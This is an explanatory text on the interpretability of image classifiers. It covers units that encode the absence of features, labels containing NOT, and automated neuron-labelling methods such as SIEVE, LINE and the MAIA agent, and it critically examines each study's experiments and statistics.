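The best argument for analysing subunits rather than whole units comes from an experiment on image captions. Bağcı and colleagues asked a model that describes photographs whether an image contained, for example, a cake, and used attribution to find the units that favoured the answer "yes". They then set those units' activations to negative multiples of their maximum and checked whether the cake disappeared from the caption while the rest of the description survived. At several rates of removal, intervening on DUNE's subunits preserved more of the other content than intervening on the original units or on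 those of four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The altered activations may be far outside the normal range, so the experiment doesn't measure what the units contribute in ordinary use. But it suggests that whole units also carry information about other content, and that intervening on them disturbs it.

DUNE treats every unit separately, so several subunits may represent the same concept. Many subunits are also active at once, sometimes with negative values. There is little reason to accept this extra complexity for a unit with one clear trigger, but dividing the inputs to 4e:55 would allow its response to cars to be ablated without removing its response to cats.

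## Units that respond when something is absent

Unit 4e:55 is active when a photograph shows a cat or the front of a car. The pictures of units discussed so far all show things like these, whose presence raises the activation. But networks also have negative weights, so other things lower a unit's activation, and the activation may be high partly because one of them is missing. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence.

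They define it by an intervention. Take an image x and add a concept, such as a spaniel's snout, while leaving everything else unchanged. The unit encodes the absence of that concept in that image if its activation falls:

activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept)

This definition is broad because a slight fall on a single image is enough to meet it, and one small negative weight could cause that. The size of the falls therefore matters, as does whether the class scores depend on them.

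Adding a snout to a photograph necessarily covers whatever was there before, so the activation may fall only because the snout hides something that excited the unit. Any experiment therefore needs to compare the effect of adding a snout with the effect of adding something irrelevant.

### A unit with one positive and one negative input

The simplest unit of this kind is

z = ReLU(a − b)

Suppose that a is active on the coat of an Irish setter and b on the snout of a Sussex spaniel.

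| Image | a | b | a − b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter's coat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Setter's coat and spaniel's snout | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spaniel's snout | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the snout to the coat lowers the activation from 3 to 1. Without the coat, the activation is 0 whether or not there is a snout, so the snout's absence matters only if the unit also has a positive input. That input can be a constant, as in ReLU(1 − b), which is active on any image without a spaniel's snout, including a photograph of a car.

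Hesse and colleagues illustrate the idea with the fruit fly, which has cells that are excited by rightward motion and inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so these cells don't respond to it as they would to something moving right. They built a small network with the same design, using weights of 1 and −1, and gave it two video frames at a time. The patch that activated the output most showed rightward motion, and integrated gradients for a rightward sequence highlighted the same motion. Neither showed that leftward motion also affects the output.

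For the setter unit, for example, activation maximisation raises a and keeps b at zero, so the best image has no snout. The best image would also have no snout if snouts didn't affect the unit, so someone looking at the picture can't tell the two cases apart.

A heat map has a different problem because b is 0 on a photograph of a setter, just as it is on the black baseline. Integrated gradients therefore assigns a credit of 3 to a and nothing to b. It would assign −2 to b on an image with both the coat and the snout, but photographs of setters rarely include a spaniel.

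The weight of −1 reveals the inhibition only to someone who already knows what b detects. Weights also revealed inhibition in the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced.

### Searching for the lowest activation

One remedy is to run activation maximisation in reverse to find the image that gives the unit its lowest value. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero and leaves no gradient to follow. For the setter unit, the search would lower a and raise b, so the picture would show a spaniel's snout. One can also search a dataset for the patches that give the lowest values. *Feature Visualization* already mentioned in 2017 that optimisation can produce an example with a very negative activation, but treated this as a way to get more varied pictures.

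The meaning of such a picture depends on the activation function that follows. A ReLU discards negative values, but a function such as tanh passes them on. In a network with tanh, a large negative value could signal that a snout is present, and the image that gives the lowest value would then show what the unit detects.

The other remedy is to compute attributions for a class on photographs of other classes, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution. For example, the attribution map for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel can have negative values at the snout. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2026) also compute maps for several classes, but they compare the maps to find the image regions specific to one class.

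Hesse and colleagues tried both remedies on a tiny network trained to decide whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue. Training gave the "no green" output a positive weight on a channel for red and blue and a negative weight on a channel for green, the same design as the setter unit. The usual methods highlighted only the red-blue pixels, while both remedies revealed the green one.

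The output for "green" had also learned to fall when red pixels were present, although these carry no information about the class. An encoded absence is therefore not necessarily useful to the classifier.

### Pasting patches into photographs

For larger networks, Hesse and colleagues tested whether the patches that give a unit its lowest values also inhibit it on ordinary photographs. They examined every channel in the last layer before the classifier, using networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they took its 100 top-activating images and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch came either from a random place or from the eight patches that activated the channel least. They also tried the most activating patches. The mean activations were:

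| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches control for the effects of covering a corner and creating unnatural edges. In VGG19, they lowered the mean by 0.30, while the least-activating patches lowered it by 2.04. Larger patches had a larger effect. At 64 × 64 pixels, the mean in VGG19 was 2.41 with random patches and −0.38 with the least-activating ones.

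The figures for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are harder to interpret. This network makes its prediction from a class token, a list of numbers that combines information from the whole image, but the patches hardly affected it. Hesse and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest activation at any position in the image. That position may be the one under the pasted patch, so a lower value does not show that the patch inhibited the unit's response to the rest of the photograph.

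Averaging causes a similar problem in VGG19. Some of the means are negative, so Hesse and colleagues must have averaged the values before the ReLU. Suppose a channel has a value of 4 at each of four positions, and a patch changes one of them to −8. The mean falls from 4 to 1. But the ReLU turns the −8 into 0, so the next layer receives values with a mean of 3, the same as if a neutral patch had covered that position. ResNet-50 adds the layer's output to an earlier signal before the ReLU, so negative values can have more effect there.

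An experiment on ResNet-50's predictions avoids this difficulty. For every photograph that the network had classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. However, the patches can also add evidence for another class, as when a patch shows another breed of dog. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any unit's activation from rising, the prediction changed for 8.2% of the photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Inhibition alone can therefore change a prediction, but it explains only a small part of the 84%. Using the patches for more than one channel might have increased the effect.

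The least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50 and 615 of the transformer's 768 units. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. This is probably true by their definition, but one would expect the same result from any unit that adds up many inputs with positive and negative weights, because some patches will lower its activation and the search picks the most extreme ones. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the effect is due to training.

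They also tested one convolutional layer in each of ResNet-50's four main stages. The effect was strong in the first and last stages but weaker in the middle two. In the second stage, for example, the mean was 0.45 with random patches and 0.38 with the least-activating ones. They suggest that the middle stages mainly combine features that are present, while the absence of complex features becomes useful near the output.

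### Labels that contain NOT

Some earlier work had given units labels containing NOT. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas. Their program starts with single concepts, combines the best ones using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the formulas whose masks overlap most with the unit's mask. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average overlap (IoU) from 0.059 to 0.099. Unit 483 received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

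This label describes where the unit is active, but not why. Suppose the unit's mask has 100 pixels, all of them on water that isn't blue, and the photographs contain 500 pixels of water, 300 of them blue. The IoU is 100/500 = 0.2 for "water" and 100/200 = 0.5 for "water AND NOT blue". The second label scores higher even if the unit responds to mud and has no input from anything blue.

Mu and Andreas edited one photograph to test the label of a unit for water that isn't blue. The unit contributes to the class "swimming hole", and when they turned the green water blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". This shows that the colour of the water affects the prediction, but because the edit both added blue and removed green, it doesn't establish whether blue inhibits the unit or green excites it. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

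Hesse and colleagues searched for labels containing NOT in VGG19 and ResNet-50 and pasted in patches that showed the concept after the NOT. For channels with these labels, the mean in VGG19 was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. On average, the concepts after the NOT did not inhibit the channels.

This is a somewhat unfair test of the labels, though. "Water AND NOT blue" refers to pixels that are water and aren't blue, so a blue patch in the corner of a photograph of green water doesn't contradict the label. A better test would recolour the water and measure the unit's activation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses concept masks made by a model instead of people, but still calculates AND NOT from the masks.

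### Telling similar classes apart

Hesse and colleagues investigated what ResNet-50 might use encoded absences for. They selected channels that supplied at least 5% of a class's positive attribution, then compared each channel's most activating patches from that class with its least activating patches from all classes. In three examples, the channel responded to features of its class, and features of a similar class inhibited it. One channel, for instance, is important for "Border collie", and features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, inhibit it. The absence of Leonberger features could help the network recognise a collie whose snout is partly hidden.

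The evidence for this is qualitative. For each channel, Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight least-activating patches, and acknowledge that the full sets are more mixed. They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence because ImageNet has so many classes. But about 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so eight randomly chosen photographs have about a 64% chance of including at least one from a dog class. A better test would be to count how often the least-activating patches come from similar classes, across all the important channels.

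### Coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions

Encoded absences can also make a classifier biased. In one collection of skin lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this by adding a synthetic patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-50 variant trained on these images relied almost entirely on the patches.

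A patch can lead the network to classify a lesion as benign in two ways, by raising the logit for "benign" or by lowering the logit for "malignant". The usual correction penalises only the first effect. If the patch adds 2 to the benign logit and subtracts 2 from the malignant one, removing the first effect still leaves "benign" with an unfair advantage of 2. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised both:

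loss = classification error + λ × (|A_benign| + |A_malignant|)

Here each A is the average attribution to that logit of the pixels inside the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To keep the comparison fair, they doubled the penalty on the benign logit when they used it alone. The average accuracies over five training runs were:

| Correction | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
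|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A network trained without any patches also reached 0.81 on images without patches. The last column shows that the new correction reduced the bias considerably but did not remove it, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias was successfully removed. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one, compared with 88% and 17% for the correction for presence alone.

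Both corrections also relied on information that a real user might lack. The penalty requires a mask showing where each patch is, and Hesse and colleagues chose λ by measuring accuracy on images without the bias. They describe only a training set and an evaluation set, so they apparently used the same images to choose λ and to report the results.

The advantage on reversed patches remained when only half the training images had the bias, with an accuracy of 0.46 using the correction for presence and 0.64 using the correction for both. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the figures were 0.56 and 0.60.

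Calculating attributions for both classes roughly doubled the compute needed for training, and more classes would increase it further. For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues therefore calculated attributions only on the photographs that contained a channel's least-activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178 on these photographs and 112 on random ones. Some of the random photographs may contain inhibiting features too, but integrated gradients are also noisy.

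The skin-lesion network had the same problem. On malignant images without a patch, the average negative attribution was already 927, and adding a patch raised it to 1,469. A negative region on a heat map is therefore only a reason to test for inhibition experimentally. Here the experiment confirmed it, since adding the patch lowered the average malignant logit from −0.06 to −0.73.

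## Testing a unit's label on newly made images

Hesse and colleagues suspected from heat maps that coloured patches made a classifier less likely to predict "malignant", and confirmed it by adding patches to photographs. Researchers can test a unit's label in the same way, treating it as a hypothesis about what activates the unit. If a unit responds to curly coats, new images of curly coats should activate it, and removing the coat from a photograph should lower its activation. Programs that make or edit images from written instructions let researchers run such tests on many units.

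Most automatic labels come from images that already activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to compare these images with a list of words and picks the best match. FALCON also considers similar images that activate the unit only weakly, as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* explains. This helps it avoid words that fit both groups. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses one model to describe the image regions that activate the unit most and a language model to condense the descriptions into a label.

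### Counting how often a unit fires

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test on generated images. Their method, SIEVE, has four steps:

1. Select: run a dataset through the network and divide the unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. Keep the unit if the ratio exceeds a threshold, usually 10, and take its 20 top-activating images.
2. Cluster: crop each image to the region where the unit is most active, and group similar crops.
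3. Hypothesise: use CLIP to find the two phrases on a fixed list that best match each group.
4. Verify: generate images from each phrase and measure how often they activate the unit strongly.

The result of the last step is the activation rate:

activation rate = generated images with activation above T / all images generated from the phrase

The threshold T is the activation that only 1% of the dataset's images exceed. Photographs chosen at random would therefore exceed T at a rate of 0.01.

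For unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, the top-activating images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The unit's activation rate was 0.26 on generated images of the beards and 0.98 on those of the coat, so Ji and colleagues reject the first label. But 0.26 is 26 times the rate for random photographs, perhaps because some of the generated beards were curly. The test shows that "curly dense coat" is a much better label, but it doesn't show that beards have no effect.

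In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, 51.46% for DnD and 46.32% for FALCON. However, Ji and colleagues calculate SIEVE's mean in a way that favours it. They discard every label whose rate is below the initial mean, then average the rest. For example, if four labels have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their mean is 0.55. Discarding the last two raises the mean to 0.85 without improving any label.

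Ji and colleagues also report results with parts of the method switched off:

| Parts of SIEVE in use | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.57% |
| Selection and clustering | 72.87% |
| Clustering and verification | 77.90% |
| Selection and verification | 81.52% |
| All three | 86.29% |

When weak labels aren't discarded, SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 28 points to 15. Even the 72.87% figure covers only units that passed the selection step, and Ji and colleagues don't say that the other methods labelled the same units. Selection adds about 8 points when the other two parts are in use. If it adds as much without verification, the lead without either step would be only about 7 points.

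The results for the output layer also suggest a small difference. Each unit there has a known class name, so Ji and colleagues could measure how similar the labels were to the correct names. SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787 with the same list of words. Discarding weak labels is still sensible for someone who wants a few reliable ones, but a fair comparison would apply the same filter to every method and report how many units are left without a label.

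### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can have a high activation rate and still be too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, images of poodles will activate it, so "poodle" may score as well as "dog". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which measures can detect such mistakes.

They express the measures from 19 studies in a common form. For a set of images, they make one list of the unit's activations and another that records whether the label fits each image. Every measure is then some calculation on the two lists. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, which is what SIEVE's activation rate estimates. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. (Some other studies use these two names the other way round.)

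One example is a unit that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the unit.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is too broad, but its recall is as high as that of "pet" because it fits all three activating photographs. The mistake shows only in the photographs of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the unit. The people who judged Network Dissection's labels saw only the patches that activated a unit most, so they could easily have accepted labels like "animal". Precision is lower for "animal" than for "pet", but it is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU is lower for all three of these labels than for "pet".

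Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two general tests. In the missing labels test, they take the correct label for a unit and randomly remove it from half the images it fits. In the extra labels test, they randomly add it to other images until it covers twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so the score should fall. They require a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, including simulated units that match a concept perfectly. For some common measures, the score fell for the following shares of real units:

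| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Inverse AUC is the probability that an image with the label activates the unit more than an image without it. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on the two groups. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

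Most of the failures occur because many units are rarely active. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest. With the correct label, the mean activation difference is 1. If the label is missing from five of the ten images, the mean is still 1 on the images that have it. The other five are counted among the 9,995 images without the label, but the mean of that group is only 0.0005. The difference falls only to 0.9995, although the label misses half of the images that activate the unit. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.71 and the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

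This problem is hard to avoid with generated images. Researchers usually compare images generated from a label with a set of ordinary photographs, and count all the photographs as lacking the label. If the label is "dog", some will show dogs. Measures that don't count missing labels are convenient here because this error doesn't affect them, but for the same reason they can't give a lower score to a label that is too narrow.

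Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on photographs, then combining them into an F1 score. In the example, "cat" has perfect precision but a recall of ⅓, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5. Alternatively, a second model can judge whether the label fits each image, including the photographs.

Passing the two tests doesn't prove that a measure is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure separated correct from incorrect labels for units of known meaning. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. But most of these units were in output layers, and hidden units may behave differently.

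### Searching for a better label

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new labels, whereas SIEVE can only choose from a fixed list of phrases. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names, generates five images for each, and records the unit's mean activation on those images as the name's score. In each of ten rounds, the language model uses the labels and scores so far to propose a new label, which the program scores in the same way. The language model then also proposes a summary of the best labels, and the program returns the label with the highest score.

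For unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting labels were "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model then tried "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No later label scored higher. Its final summary was "table-based exercise", at 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues think this summary captures the broader feature the unit has learned, but its low score is evidence against this. The unit may respond to pool tables and weights separately, or to something about the rooms that contain them. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to focus on the highest-scoring label and miss a unit's other triggers.

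They then compared LINE with other methods on 100 units in each of six networks, calculating inverse AUC and the mean activation difference on generated images. For the correlation, they used SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, to score how well a label fits each photograph in a dataset.

| Method | Inverse AUC | Mean activation difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
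| LINE, best starting label only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE comes first on all three measures, but the search itself mainly improves the two that use generated images, which makes sense because it tries to maximise activation on such images. The correlations are very low for every method. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation. These figures hardly support Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that LINE's labels agree with the whole range of activations. Mistakes by SigLIP may lower the correlation, and so may triggers that a single label leaves out.

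LINE and the tests on generated images also used the same image generator, which might have given LINE an advantage. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for LINE's search, inverse AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the correlation hardly changed, so the advantage was small.

### Removing the object from a photograph

A generated image contains more than the labelled object. For example, a generator prompted for a dumbbell may also draw the arm lifting it. A high activation would then not show whether the unit responds to dumbbells or arms. Ghorbani and Zou's photographs of dumbbells had the same problem. Editing the dumbbell out of a photograph can distinguish the two, because ideally nothing else changes.

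Zaigrajew and colleagues gave photographs to an image editor and told it to remove the object that LINE had named. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is better evidence for the labels than the generated images are, because the units were active on the original photographs.

The image editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the photograph. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered the activations by itself. For one unit, the activation rose after one of six edits. Using the same editor to remove an unrelated object of similar size would help measure the effect of editing itself, just as Hesse and colleagues used random patches to measure the effect of pasting.

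LINE's generator could not draw "weighted axis" properly, so the low score for that label is weak evidence about the unit. LINE also instructs the generator to vary the camera angle and lighting, and for abstract labels these instructions sometimes influenced the image more than the label did.

Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, where the generated aerial views looked quite different from the real ones. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75.45% on this network and 84.40% on one trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43.16% and 56.90%. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but a correct label would also score badly if the generator produced poor images of what it describes, so someone has to look at the images before rejecting a label. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar difficulties with medical images.

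### An agent that designs its own experiments

SIEVE and LINE follow the same steps for every unit. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built a system called MAIA that instead chooses its next experiment after each result. Its core is GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. GPT-4V writes short Python programs that retrieve a unit's 15 top-activating photographs, generate new images or edit existing ones, and measure the unit's activation on them.

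In one case, MAIA generated images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to test whether the wearer affected the unit's response. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. MAIA's interpretation of the results may be biased by its expectations, as a person's can be, so it can have the images described by a new copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments.

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN, a captioning program that labels a fixed set of images. They used 100 units from each of three networks. For a quarter of the units, human experts also wrote labels after running experiments with MAIA's tools. The comparison had three steps:

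1. For each label, a language model wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated images. With three labels, this made 42 descriptions per unit.
2. For each label, another copy of the language model chose the seven descriptions that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least.
3. An image generator drew the chosen descriptions, and the researchers compared the unit's average activations on the two groups.

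MAIA's labels predicted strong activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often as well as the experts' labels. Pooling the descriptions also helps to reveal incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", the language model may choose a description of a dog as one that doesn't match the label, and the resulting image will activate the unit anyway. This only works if another method has found that the unit responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues class the comparison as a variant of the mean activation difference, so it may also favour labels that are too narrow.

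Nobody knows the correct label for most real units. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore also built artificial units, using a program that detects an object from a description in words. An artificial unit's activation is the probability that the object is present, so the description is the unit's correct label. MAIA's labels matched these descriptions about as well as the experts' labels did. This shows that MAIA can often find a correct label when one exists. It may do worse on a real unit such as 4e:55, which responds to several unrelated things, or on a unit whose trigger is hard to put into words.

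Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs people to guide it, because it tends to look for confirmation and to draw conclusions from small samples. For example, unit 162 has an activation rate of 0.26, so at least one of three generated images of beards would activate it strongly about 59% of the time. An agent that stopped there might well accept the label "small round beards".

Later systems have changed MAIA's programming more than its basic method. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which can split an experiment across several blocks of code, reuse earlier results, and use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenMAIA, also from 2025, runs on open-source models.

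In *AnyBottle* (2026), a compact version of MAIA labels individual concepts and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend small experiments of one to three prompts or edits each. The 25 rounds can add up to a reasonable sample only if the agent keeps testing the same hypothesis. Testing a new hypothesis in each round would repeat the problem that Rott Shaham and colleagues warned about.

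### From the unit to the output

Activation rates, LINE's scores and MAIA's comparison all measure how an image affects a unit, so they would stay the same if the unit had no connection to the output. Oikarinen and colleagues also limit their framework to descriptions of what excites a unit, because most existing studies evaluate such descriptions and the approach applies more generally. They think a complete explanation should cover how the unit affects the output too, which may need a different description.

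SIEVE's selection step doesn't fill this gap, because the ratio it uses depends only on activations. A unit that fires strongly on curly coats but has outgoing weights of zero would pass, even though Ji and colleagues present the step as a way to leave out units that contribute nothing useful to the network's decisions.

The project web page *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (MIT CSAIL, 2024) describes a network that learned to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed had its own typical background. The researchers asked MAIA to find units in the last layer that responded to a breed whatever the background, and trained a new classifier on those units alone. When the backgrounds were mixed up, the new classifier's accuracy approached that of a network fine-tuned on balanced images. MAIA's judgements were therefore good enough to choose useful units, but the experiment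 doesn't show how the original classifier had used them.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues ablated unit 39 of a ResNet-50, a unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly on classes of cat. This shows that the unit matters for recognising cats, but it doesn't confirm the label "eyes", because ablating a unit that responds to cats' ears could lower accuracy on the same classes.

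Combining image edits with an intervention on the unit would test both whether the unit responds to the labelled feature and whether that response affects the class logit. One could remove the eyes from a photograph of a cat and measure how far the logit falls, then repeat the edit while holding unit 39 at its original activation. If the logit falls by 3 the first time and by only 2 the second, the unit's response to the edit accounts for 1 of the 3 points. The photographs would also need a control edit, since the editor may change more than the eyes.
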